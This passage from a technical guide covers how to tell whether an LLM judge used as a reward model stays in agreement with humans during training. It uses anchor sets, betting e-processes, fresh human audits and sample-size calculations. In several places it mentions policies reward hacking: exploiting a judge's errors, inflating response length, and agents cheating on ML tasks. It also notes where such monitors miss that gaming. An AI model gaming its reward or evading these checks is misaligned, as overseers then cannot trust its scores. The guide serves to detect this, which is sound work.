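Li tests for a shift with a *betting e-process*, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor, the bankroll is multiplied by

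e = 1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the score. If the judge has not changed, g averages g₀, so e averages 1 and the bet is fair. If the judge has become more lenient, g is usually above g₀ and the bankroll tends to grow. Suppose g₀ is 0.55, meaning that the judge used to score 0.10 above the human ratings on average, and λ is 1:

| Anchor | Human rating | Judge's score | g | e | Bankroll |
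|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.075 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.200 | 1.23 |

Three anchors are too few to support a conclusion. The alarm sounds when the bankroll reaches a high threshold such as 100. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Otherwise the gambler could stop on reaching 100 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Statisticians call this result *Ville's inequality*. It holds only if the bankroll never becomes negative, so λ can't exceed 1/g₀, which is about 1.8 here.

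A second gambler bets that the judge has become harsher, using e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g). With two bets per rubric, five rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness, give ten bets. If each bet has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. For R rubrics and an overall false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold for each bet is 2R/α.

A rule then combines the two monitors' alarms into a verdict, using a *guard window* of W positions. The verdict is "judge" if only the anchor monitor raises an alarm and "system" if only the main monitor does. If both do, the verdict is "judge" unless the anchor alarm came more than W positions after the main one. The rule is designed to return "judge" when the product and the judge have both changed, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

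### How well it worked

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries). In each stream, the judge changed at position 300. The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is a swap between two models and not a silent patch to one. Detection depended heavily on the anchors:

| Number of anchors | One re-scored every | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
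|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 positions | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 positions | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 positions | 100% (60 of 60 runs) | 83% |

The threshold explains much of the difference. With an anchor at every twentieth position, only 45 re-scored anchors remain after position 300, so the bankroll must grow by about 11% per anchor to get from 1 to 100. With an anchor at every fifth position, 180 remain, and 2.6% is enough. Half of the detections on HelpSteer2 still took 498 positions or more. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% for the same change, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed.

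The other real change was a stricter prompt for the same model, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. This lowered scores enough to set off the main monitor as well, so the alarm from the anchors had to come in time. On HelpSteer2, with 200 anchors and a guard window of 50 positions, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs. Widening the window to 300 reduced that to 10, and the other 110 runs got the right verdict. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, the number of wrong verdicts fell from 5 to 0. The method can mislead when there are too few anchors. In a test where only the judge changed, through an artificial drop of 0.25 in its scores, the rule with 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

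The bets depend on the average gap, so they can miss a change that doesn't move the average. The version change moved the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 by only −0.008, although 30% of the items got a different score. Anchors from all topics also share one set of bets, so a change that affects only code would be harder to detect. Splitting 200 anchors among six topics would leave about 33 for each and raise the threshold sixfold.

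The experiments also compare the bets with what Li calls the industry default, a *z-test* on a rolling window. This test checks whether the recent average differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain, and the team repeats it after every new observation with a 5% false-alarm rate each time. On HelpSteer2 it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and on TL;DR in 67%. The 5% applies to a single test. Over n independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

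1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 75% at n = 27. Tests on a rolling window overlap, so the formula is only a guide for Li's streams, which had 240 anchor observations each. But it applies directly to a team that tests a new sample for a fall after every round. In a run of 27 rounds, such a team would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. The betting process raised a false alarm in 3% of streams. Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting change, also kept false alarms low once Li had calibrated it on extra streams, but it caught the version change in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2.

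A training team can borrow the anchors but not the whole rule, because the main monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct and reacts only when they fall. Under reward hacking, those scores rise while a frozen judge's scores on the anchors don't change, so neither monitor would raise an alarm and the verdict would be "none". The anchor bet on leniency is the most useful part, because a judge's growing leniency can look like improvement in the model being trained.

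Most training teams can also re-score the whole set at once, which is simpler. If the judge always gives the same output the same score, any difference from the first scoring means something has changed, so no test is needed. If its scores vary between calls, the team can treat the average g over the set as one observation per round, but must then estimate g₀ from several scorings. Li did not face this problem because the simulations reused one stored score per item from each judge.

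### Reading published curves of updated judges

When the judge Jₜ is updated during training, re-scoring a fixed set can show whether its agreement with humans changes from round to round. Several papers report this agreement across rounds, and most of the trends are flat or rising.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. A single model based on Llama 2 70B wrote responses, scored them, and learned to prefer its highest-scored responses to its lowest-scored ones. The researchers tested its judgment on held-out human rankings. Over three iterations, the share of pairs that it ordered as people did rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the later iterations added no new examples of judging. One of the five measures of agreement, the share of responses with a perfect score that people had also ranked best, rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and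 then fell to 43.2%.

People wrote the responses in that test. Over the same iterations, the average length of the model's own responses grew from 1,092 to 2,552. Nobody compared the model's scores for these longer responses with human labels, so the rise to 81.7% doesn't show that it judged them well. The researchers did have people compare responses on 50 instructions, and later iterations won more often against a baseline. This supports the claim that the policy improved but doesn't measure how well the model judges. The paper mentions the growth in length and leaves open whether reward hacking can occur in such a loop.

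Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to individual steps of mathematical reasoning. After the initial training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8%, 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2% on the 500 fixed pairs, and their 72-billion-parameter model scored 95.6%, 95.8%, 95.2% and 95.6%. They see a decline and recovery, and suggest that the models judged better as their mathematics improved. But one pair is 0.2 points, so the larger model's changes amount to one to three pairs. A safer reading is that further training did not make the models worse at judging these pairs. Models labeled the pairs, so the scores measure agreement with other models, not with humans. The pairs also stayed the same while the larger model's solutions to problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, and the average step became 58% longer.

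The *J-Zero* judge has the clearest rise. Chu and colleagues tested it after every iteration on RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models, and its average accuracy rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95%. The net gain came entirely from Hard pairs, in which the better response is plainer than the worse one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. It fell by 0.74 points on Easy pairs, in which the better response is also the more elaborate one, and barely changed on Normal pairs, which are between the two in difficulty.

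The researchers conclude that the judge became a stronger reward model, and they dismiss the loss on Easy pairs because a strong policy seldom writes an obviously bad response. The numbers fit at least as well with a judge that has only learned to give less weight to elaborate style. Such a judge would gain on Hard pairs, lose a little on Easy ones, and stay level in between, without recognizing quality any better. That would still be useful in training, since a policy can easily learn to sound polished, but it would protect against only one known weakness, and the policy might find others.

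The same paper shows how much a fixed benchmark can miss. The researchers trained the judge on pairs of responses, labeling one response in each pair as better based on how the two were made. In half of the pairs, the response labeled better came from splitting the task into subtasks. When the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses in that half, it preferred the one labeled better in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration, and in fewer than half through the third. According to Claude's preferences, many of the judge's training labels were backward during the early iterations, yet the judge's RM-Bench average rose throughout. The paper does not report how accurate the judge was on the policy's latest responses.

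Stable accuracy is also a useful result for an updated judge, since updates can damage it. In *Cooper* (2025), where the reward model and the policy train together, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed around 89.7%, with fluctuations below half a point, so the updates did not damage it on those items. A small drop is not necessarily bad. In one variant of *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, the reward model learned only from comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one. Its measured performance fell slightly, but the policy's performance fell less. A judge that specializes in current outputs may become less accurate on older ones that it no longer has to score.

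### How a gold set wears out

A gold set becomes less useful the longer a team relies on it. One reason is *leakage*, where information about the items reaches the judge. This happens through careless prompt tuning, and also when a team tries many versions of a judge and keeps the one that scores best on the set, since some of that version's lead is luck. If the set is a public benchmark, a new judge's base model may also have seen the items in training. A team can check for leakage by labeling some new items from the same source. If the judge does clearly better on the old items, it has probably adapted to them.

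A set can also become *saturated*, meaning the judge already gets nearly everything right. The *J-Zero* judge started at 98.69% on the safety part of RM-Bench and gained 0.10 points. A saturated set can still reveal damage to the judge, but it can't show much improvement or help a team choose between two good judges.

A gold set wears out most seriously when training changes the policy's outputs, because fewer of them then resemble anything in the set. Accuracy on the old items becomes weak evidence of accuracy on current outputs, as the reward hacking in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed. A simple check is to sort the current outputs into the groups used to build the gold set. If the longest gold item has 400 words and half of the current outputs have more than 600, the set contains no evidence about the judge's accuracy on that half.

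Human standards can change as well. Li notes that if the meaning of a rubric shifts, the gap between the judge's scores and the old ratings becomes hard to interpret, and recommends periodically re-labeling the anchors by the current standard. The original labels should stay on file, because comparing them with the new ones directly measures rater drift.

When the set no longer resembles the current outputs, the team should add a new block of examples and keep the old one. The new block can come from outputs that people labeled in a fresh audit. If the loop also trains the judge on audited outputs, the team has to set the new block aside before that training begins.

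The two blocks need separate lines on the chart. Suppose the judge agrees with humans on 90% of the 300 items in the old block and 75% of the 200 items from round 6. Agreement on the merged set is 84%, so a single line would show a six-point drop in round 6 even if the judge had not changed.

The team should also run every saved version of the judge on the new block. If the original judge also gets 75%, the newer outputs are harder for it and the judge has not become worse. If the original judge gets 85%, the updates since then have made the judge worse on the outputs it now has to score. This comparison is possible only while the old versions still run, which is a good reason to save the weights of a judge the team owns and to note the retirement dates of one it rents. The new block will also become outdated, because the policy keeps changing after round 6.

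## Having humans label a sample of each round's new outputs

A gold set contains none of the policy's current outputs, so a team also needs fresh audits, in which people and the judge label the same sample of those outputs. If the sample is random, the share of matching labels estimates Aₜ directly. The audit takes human work in every round, and its accuracy is limited by how well the outputs are sampled and how consistently people label them.

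### Meta's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes an early large-scale version of this practice. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses from different variants of the model, and marked how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning because, according to the report, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it learned from. Meta continued the practice with its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting preference data on images using responses from a pool of recent models, which the team updated every week.

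Meta held out 1,000 human comparisons from each batch it collected for Llama 2 to test its reward models. Their accuracy rose as the batches accumulated and had not leveled off by the end. But each result comes from a reward model retrained on more data, so the rise reflects the benefit of more labels, not how much accuracy last week's reward model had lost on this week's outputs. A team that collects such batches can measure that loss without extra labels by scoring each new batch with the old reward model before retraining.

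The report also breaks accuracy down by how clear the preference was. The helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated their choice significantly better, 67.5% where they rated it better, 60.9% where they rated it slightly better, and 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. Near-ties became more common over the 14 batches, which by itself lowers average accuracy. If the four grades made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a late one, a reward model with these accuracies would drop from 70% to 62% overall without getting worse at any grade. An audit of pairs should therefore record how strongly the labeler prefers the chosen response.

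### Drawing and labeling the sample

The best time to draw the sample is right after a policy update, before the next update uses the judge's scores. Human labels can take days, so a team that can't pause training should save the checkpoint and be ready to roll back to it. In continuous reinforcement learning, the team can audit every few hundred steps. It should set the schedule in advance, because if it audits only when something looks wrong, it will have no baseline for comparison. An extra audit makes sense after a sudden jump in the judge's scores or before a change of judge, but the team should keep the results separate from those of the scheduled audits.

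The training program should log every output with the judge's score so that the team can draw outputs from the log at random. Outputs generated separately for the audit may differ from those the judge scored in training, for instance because someone used a lower sampling temperature, which makes the policy's choices less varied. It is better to draw prompts first and then one output per prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to share strengths and faults, so 400 labels on 50 prompts, eight each, provide much less information than 400 labels on 400 prompts. The mix of prompts should also stay the same from audit to audit, because a batch of harder prompts could make the judge appear to be failing.

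Labelers should not see the judge's score, the round number or the checkpoint's name. Someone who knows that the judge gave a reply a 9 will probably look for reasons to agree. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for evaluating agents that talk to businesses' customers. The first human reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. The team should shuffle the queue and, for pairs, randomize which response comes first. Labelers may still guess the round from the style, for example when every reply opens with sympathy. Mixing in outputs from earlier rounds makes guessing harder and also helps detect rater drift.

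For each item, the team should save the prompt and output, the policy checkpoint, and the judge's version, prompt and original score. It should also save the item's chance of being drawn, which it will need if it samples some outputs more heavily than others. For each human label, it should record who gave it and when, plus a short reason if the labeler rejected the output. The reasons take little extra time to write, and the team can use them to find shared faults, such as one that appears in 15 of 40 rejected replies.

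A team with time for 400 judgments could use 250 on new outputs, 75 on second labels for some of those outputs, and 75 on old items. Whether 250 is enough depends on how large a drop in agreement the team needs to detect.

### Which outputs to sample

A random sample is the natural default, but a team can also draw from narrower pools that answer other questions.

| Pool | Question it answers | Main limitation |
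|---|---|---|
| Random outputs from the round | How often does the judge match people on what the policy now writes? | Contains few bad outputs once the policy is good |
| Pairs used for training | How often does training favor the better response? | Leaves out the outputs that training ignores |
| The judge's top-scored outputs | Does the judge reward outputs that people reject? | Makes even a stable judge look too generous |
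| Outputs on which judges disagree | What kinds of output does the judge get wrong? | Cannot give overall agreement on its own |

Only the random sample estimates Aₜ without further calculation, so its result belongs on the main chart. Luo and Gao's experience shows why the sample should cover the judge's final verdict on real outputs. Their system, which combines many small judges into one verdict, had been in production for more than a year when auditors first checked its verdicts on live conversations. Every measure of the individual parts had looked acceptable, but for failures that the agent could have avoided, Youden's J (the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate in the earlier pass/fail example) was −0.022, no better than chance.

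Pairs used for training can differ greatly from random pairs. Some methods update the policy only on the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses, so the other six have no influence. GRPO uses all eight but gives more weight to those far from the group average. A team using GRPO can draw pairs of responses to the same prompt with probability proportional to the difference in their advantages, then ask people which response is better. The share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly then gives more weight to pairs that matter more in training.

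Reward hacking is likely to appear first in the outputs the judge scores highest. But high scores are partly due to judge errors that happen to favor the output, so people will rate these outputs lower than the judge does even without reward hacking. The team should therefore compare the gap between judge and human scores in each round with the gap for the same share of outputs in round 1. If the top 5% had an average judge score of 8.8 and an average human score of 7.6 in round 1, the baseline gap is 1.2. Scores of 9.0 and 6.5 in round 6 would give a gap of 2.5, more than double the baseline.

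*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared judges by having people rate the answers each judge scored highest. A separate policy wrote six answers for each of 401 driving scenarios, and each judge picked one per scenario. The picks of the team's final judge averaged 78.6 out of 100, higher than those of its previous version. All the judges chose from the same answers, so a better policy cannot explain the difference.

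#### Why disagreements mislead

Cases where two judges disagree are an efficient place to look for errors, because at least one judge must be wrong. But they can't show how accurate the judges are overall. With yes/no labels, exactly one of the two judges matches the human on each disagreement, so their match rates on these cases always add up to 100%, however accurate the judges are.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used two model judges to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The judges agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs, or 93.6%. The researchers also collected 31 blind human labels, deliberately concentrating on difficult cases, especially disagreements. After they excluded unclear labels, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25 runs, or 76%. Prasad and colleagues call this a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Even so, agreement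 between the judges did not guarantee agreement with the human, who disagreed with both in five of the 23 usable cases where the judges agreed with each other.

*Sampling weights* can correct for oversampling if the team knows how it drew the cases. Let πᵢ be the chance that output i had of being drawn, and let mᵢ be 1 if the judge's label matches the human's and 0 if not. The corrected estimate of agreement is

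A = Σ(mᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Suppose a round has 10,000 outputs, and two judges disagree on 1,000 of them. The team labels 100 random disagreements and 100 random outputs from the other 9,000. The main judge matches people on 55 of the first hundred and 95 of the second. The unweighted result is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Each labeled disagreement stands for 10 outputs and each of the other labeled items for 90, so the weighted result is

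(55 × 10 + 95 × 90) / 10,000 = 91%

A team that labeled only disagreements would have found 55%, and weighting could not have corrected that figure, because the other 9,000 outputs had no chance of being selected. Weighting cannot correct the BAITBENCH figure either, because nobody assigned the difficult cases a known probability of selection.

The same problem arises when a team audits an equal number of outputs at each of the judge's score levels, such as 50 per level. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the rate of exact agreement can be substantially off when reviewers receive exam papers selected by their original scores. The analysis also applies when people check an automated scoring engine's output. Reweighting gives the estimate the correct expected value, but the usual formulas for its uncertainty may no longer hold.

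### VeriFine: auditing when the judge falls behind

A fixed schedule has people label outputs even when nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues, from NVIDIA and three universities, built VeriFine, a system that requests human labels when progress stalls or the judge's scores stop tracking the policy's performance. In their main experiment, the policy receives camera images from a car, explains what matters in the scene, and plans a path. The judge checks five yes/no criteria, such as whether the planned action is safe and whether the explanation refers to things visible in the images. A large judge, Claude Opus 5 with a detailed rubric, takes about 21 seconds per answer, which is too slow for training. The researchers therefore trained a small *student judge* to imitate it. The student takes 0.07 seconds per answer and supplies the reward.

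The trigger relies on a fixed set of 2,134 driving scenarios with expert-checked reference explanations. The current policy answers these scenarios anew at each check, so the results can reflect policy shift, which a frozen gold set cannot detect. A separate model, not a person, compares each answer with the reference explanation. This model, the *reference-based evaluator*, stays the same throughout, and its scores correlate at 0.82 with human scores on the final judge test set.

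Let P be the policy's average score from the evaluator and R its average score from the current judge. A Δ marks the change since the previous check. VeriFine computes two statistics:

recent progress = average of the last K values of ΔP

G = |ΔR − ΔP|

Low recent progress means the policy has stalled, and a large G means the judge's score and the evaluator's score are changing by different amounts. If the judge's average rises by 2.0 points and the evaluator's by 0.3, G is 1.7. The system checks every 150 training steps with K = 4 and a threshold of 0.5. The appendix does not specify which of the two statistics the threshold applies to, so another team would have to choose its own rule.

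It is safer for a team that borrows G to track the signed gap from the start of the round as well. G is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which score rose more. It is also 1.7 if the evaluator's score rises by 2.0 and the judge's by 0.3, which suggests that the judge is missing real progress, not that the policy is fooling it. G also covers only the time since the last check. If the judge's score gained 0.4 points on the evaluator's at every check, G would never reach 0.5, yet the gap would grow to 7.2 points over the 18 checks in a run of 2,700 steps.

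If scores on individual scenarios changed between checks with a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically move the average over 2,134 scenarios by about half a point. A threshold of 0.5 on a 100-point scale would then cause frequent false alarms.

The evaluator is also a model, trained on about 500,000 examples scored by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It may therefore share errors with the judge, and G does not detect errors they share. G can indicate when to collect human labels, but it cannot replace them.

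#### What happened to agreement

The researchers collected human scores in two batches. The first contained mostly ordinary driving situations, with answers from the initial policy. They used 433 cases to refine the judge and kept 514 for testing. The second contained challenging situations, such as pedestrians and obstacles entering the car's lane, with answers from the updated policy. They used 179 of these cases to refine the judge and 218 to test it.

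The first-round student judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the first test batch but only 0.07 on the second. After refinement, the second-round student reached 0.74 on that second batch.

The fall from 0.72 to 0.07 partly reflects how the second batch was selected, not just the policy shift. The batch deliberately emphasized new policy failures, outputs near the limit of what the judge could assess, and cases on which the judge and people disagreed, so it would have shown low agreement even if the policy had not changed. To isolate the effect of the shift, the researchers could have labeled a random sample of the updated policy's answers or applied the same selection rule to the initial policy's answers, but they report neither comparison. The 0.07 shows that the judge was nearly useless on an important kind of case, but it doesn't show how common such cases were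 or how far overall agreement had fallen.

Selection also exaggerates the improvement from 0.07 to 0.74. If people choose cases because the old judge got them wrong, a new judge with different errors will do better on them even if it is no better in general. The 0.74 is more informative than the gain, because the second-round judge did about as well on these hard cases as the first had done on ordinary ones, and the researchers had not used the test cases to refine it.

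#### How the researchers repaired the judge

For each repair, experts first scored the selected cases. An AI agent then proposed changes to the large judge's rubric and tested each version against the experts' scores. It kept a change only if agreement improved on the new cases without falling substantially on the old ones. When the agent could make no more progress, experts reviewed the remaining disagreements along with the judge's explanations. They could clarify a criterion, correct the judge, or revise their own scores. This process raised the large judge's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.85 without changing the underlying model. The student then learned from answers the large judge had labeled.

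The old cases stay in the set because a fix for pedestrian cases could easily make the judge worse at assessing ordinary traffic. In the third round, the researchers added no new cases and worked on the remaining errors in both batches. The student's correlation on the combined test set rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

Experts who revise their scores after reading the judge's explanation may agree with the judge because the explanation persuaded them. To guard against this, the researchers had a different group of annotators score the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, then froze those labels. Any team that discusses disagreements with its labelers similarly needs to keep the cases it discusses separate from the cases it uses for measurement.

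The clearest evidence that the repairs helped training comes from runs on randomly chosen driving scenarios. Each run started from the same initial policy, which scored 60.56 with the reference-based evaluator. Training with the first student judge lowered the score to 58.71, even though that judge had a correlation of 0.72 on ordinary cases. The policy scored 65.32 after training with the second judge and 68.53 after training with the third.

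When the judge also helped choose the training scenarios, the final policy reached 71.61. From the second round to the third, the policy's score rose by 1.0 point according to the fixed evaluator but by 3.5 points according to the final judge. Zhou and colleagues say that the judge is more permissive because it can accept sound answers that differ from the reference. The third policy, the only one trained on that version of the judge, may instead have learned to exploit its errors. Human scores for a random sample of each policy's answers would help decide between these explanations.

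### Keeping human labels comparable

A fresh audit compares the judge's labels with human labels, so a change in how people label can look like a change in the judge. Luo and Gao measured both against a reference that expert auditors had reviewed. Over four and a half months, Youden's J rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for the human reviewers, depending on the kind of label, and by 0.17 to 0.55 for the judge. New guidelines, reviewer training, new judge versions and changes in the audit sample all fell within that period, so it is unclear which of them caused the improvement. Whatever the cause, human labels can change noticeably within months, as they did here.

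Even an improvement in the human labels distorts the trend. Suppose a judge gives the correct label 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labelers'. If the labelers are right 80% of the time, the two agree on 71% of items. Now suppose the labelers improve to 88%, which raises their J by 0.16 if both kinds of error are equally common. Agreement rises to 77%, so the judge seems to have gained six points even though it hasn't changed.

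#### Relabeling old items

To detect such changes, a team can put old items back into the queue without telling the labelers. Similarly, when exam boards reuse an essay question, they have this year's scorers grade some of last year's papers and compare the two sets of scores.

The comparison can go wrong if the team selects old items by their original labels. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which every paper is scored 1 or 2, and the new scorers give each score half the time, whatever the paper's first score. If the exam board selects 50 papers with each original score, the average stays at 1.5, and nothing seems to have changed. If it selects 10 papers with a 1 and 90 with a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new scorers look strict. If it selects 80 with a 1 and 20 with a 2, the average rises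 from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same scorers look lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend using papers that two people scored on the first occasion. They take the papers to which the first person gave a certain score and compare the second person's original scores with the scores from the new occasion. In their simulations, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms when the old papers were balanced by score. The recommended comparison had an average false-alarm rate of roughly 1% to 2%, regardless of how the papers were selected.

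The same approach works for pass/fail labels. Suppose that in round 1 a second labeler accepted 90% of the outputs the first had accepted and 30% of those the first had rejected. In round 5, the team relabels 50 accepted and 50 rejected outputs from round 1, and the labelers accept 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. These rates match those from round 1, so there is no sign of drift, even though total acceptances rose from 50 to 60. If the team has no second labels from round 1, it should draw the old items at random from the original sample.

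Once a team has measured drift in the labelers' standard, it can estimate the effect on agreement. Suppose agreement on fresh outputs falls from 88% to 80%, and on a random set of old items the frozen judge agrees with 90% of the original labels and 85% of the new ones. The change in standard may account for about five of the eight points. This assumes that the standard changed by the same amount for old and new kinds of output, and that both sets of labels used the same number of people per item. A three-person consensus in round 1, for example, would not be comparable to a single label in round 5.

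Drift can be small when scorers are well trained and closely supervised. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that cumulative drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. But this is a company's summary of research on exam scoring, and labelers who judge whether a chat reply is helpful often have looser criteria. A team would need to measure its own drift to know whether it is negligible.

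#### Second labels and adjudication

When a second person labels part of each audit, the agreement between the two labelers gives the human ceiling for the current outputs. The second labeler must not see the first person's labels. Rotating the pairs also helps, because two people who always work together can develop a shared standard that differs from the rest of the team's.

When labels conflict, a more experienced reviewer can decide. In Luo and Gao's system, this reviewer sees the human label, the judge's label and the judge's reasoning. This helps find the cause of an error, but it may bias the decision toward the judge's label. When the goal is to measure agreement, the reviewer should see both labels without the reasoning and without being told who gave each one.

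Reviewing only the disagreements creates another bias. Suppose the judge and the labelers agree on 320 of 400 outputs, and the reviewer sides with the judge on 40 of the other 80. The judge now appears to be right on 360 outputs, or 90%. But if the judge and the labelers were both wrong on 5% of the outputs where they agreed, the judge was right on only 344, or 86%. Reviewing disagreements can only raise the judge's apparent accuracy, because nobody checks the cases where both made the same mistake. The reviewer should also receive a random sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disagreements, and the team should weight the results to account for the sampling. The team should also keep the original blind labels so it can compare the judge's agreement with one labeler to the human ceiling.

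Luo and Gao's system also tests reviewers without warning by putting items with known labels into the ordinary queue. Regular tests on such items led the team to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. Reassignments can improve the labels but also change the labeling standard, which is one reason to record who labeled each item.

These checks work only while the reference remains independent of the people being tested. Late in Luo and Gao's study, the reviewers' labels stopped differing from the audit reference. Luo and Gao treat human accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. A team that sees this happen can ask an outside expert to label 50 of the items without seeing any earlier labels.

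## How many human labels to buy and when to call a fall real

In a fresh audit, people label only a sample of a round's outputs, so measured agreement varies between rounds even when the judge, the policy and the labelers stay the same. A team needs to know how large this random variation is before it can treat a fall as real.

### The uncertainty of one audit

If true agreement is p and people label n randomly chosen outputs, the measured figure typically misses p by about one standard error:

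SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

About 95% of audits come within 1.96 standard errors of the true agreement rate, p. At 80% agreement with 200 labels, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, so the margin is ±5.5 points. An audit that finds 80% is therefore consistent with a true rate from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The margin is 7.8 points with 100 labels, 3.9 with 400, and still 2.8 with 800.

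This formula is unreliable for small groups, such as the bad outputs behind the false acceptance rate. If an audit of 200 outputs contains 20 bad ones and the judge accepts 3 of them, the rate is 15% and the formula gives a range of −1% to 31%. A rate can't be negative. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of bad outputs, and z is 1.96. The resulting interval is 5% to 36%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail labels. It warns against the popular bootstrap, which recomputes a result on random resamples of the same data, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the small-sample tests.

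### Comparing two rounds

When a team compares two rounds, both figures have sampling error. With n labels in each round, the standard error of the difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. To have an 80% chance of an alarm, the true fall must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

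n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True agreement falls from 80% to | Labels needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 135 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,090 |

The fall is squared in the denominator, so detecting a fall half as large takes almost four times as many labels. The 250 labels per round in the earlier example are enough to detect a fall of about 11 points. If the team would ignore a rise, it can use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which reduces the labels needed from 290 to about 230.

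A larger first audit can also save labels, because the team reuses it in every later comparison. Six rounds of 290 labels take 1,740 in total. Using about 450 in round 1 and 230 in each of the next five reduces the total to 1,600 and gives the team the same chance of detecting a fall to 70% in any one comparison.

### What each label is worth

These calculations count every label as independent evidence, which labels on responses to the same prompt are not. With m labeled responses per prompt, the number of independent labels that would be equally informative is

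n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's successes on two responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, 400 labels spread over 50 prompts are worth only 129. The same formula applies when several people label one output. If the judge's match with one labeler has a correlation of 0.5 with its match with another, two labels on each of 200 outputs are worth 267 single labels. Second labels are still necessary for the human ceiling, but they are an expensive way to measure agreement more precisely.

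Using the same prompts in each audit, by contrast, can reduce the number of labels needed. Some prompts are hard for the judge in every round, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the team compares rounds prompt by prompt. If successes on the same prompt in two rounds have a correlation of 0.3, the number of labels needed to detect a ten-point fall drops from 290 to about 205. But the comparison then depends on the same few hundred prompts throughout the run.

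Stratified sampling reduces the error when agreement differs between groups. If half of a round's outputs are short, with 95% agreement, and half are long, with 60%, sampling the two groups equally takes 18% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. The saving rises to 28% if 31% of the labels go to short outputs and 69% to long ones, where there is more uncertainty, with sampling weights to correct for the imbalance.

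### Slow declines and sudden drops

Teams often compare each round with the one before, which works badly when agreement falls a little at a time. If agreement falls from 84% to 74% over six rounds in two-point steps, and the team labels 250 outputs per round, the standard error of the difference between the last two rounds is 3.9 points, nearly twice the actual fall between them. Each step looks like noise, and the baseline also falls because it is reset to the previous round's agreement each time.

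Comparing with round 1 keeps the baseline fixed. A trend line goes further and uses all 1,500 labels:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(Aₜ − Ā) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Aₜ is the measured agreement in round t, and a bar over a symbol means its average over the rounds. In this example, the expected slope is −2 points per round, with a standard error of 0.6. The table gives the chance that each test, at the 5% level, detects the slow decline by round 6. It also covers a judge whose agreement with humans stays at 80% for five rounds and then drops to 70%.

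| Test after round 6 | Two points lost per round | Sudden drop in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 6 against round 5 | 7% | 74% |
| Round 6 against round 1 | 79% | 74% |
| Round 6 against the average of rounds 1–5 | 52% | 90% |
| Trend over all six rounds | 90% | 61% |

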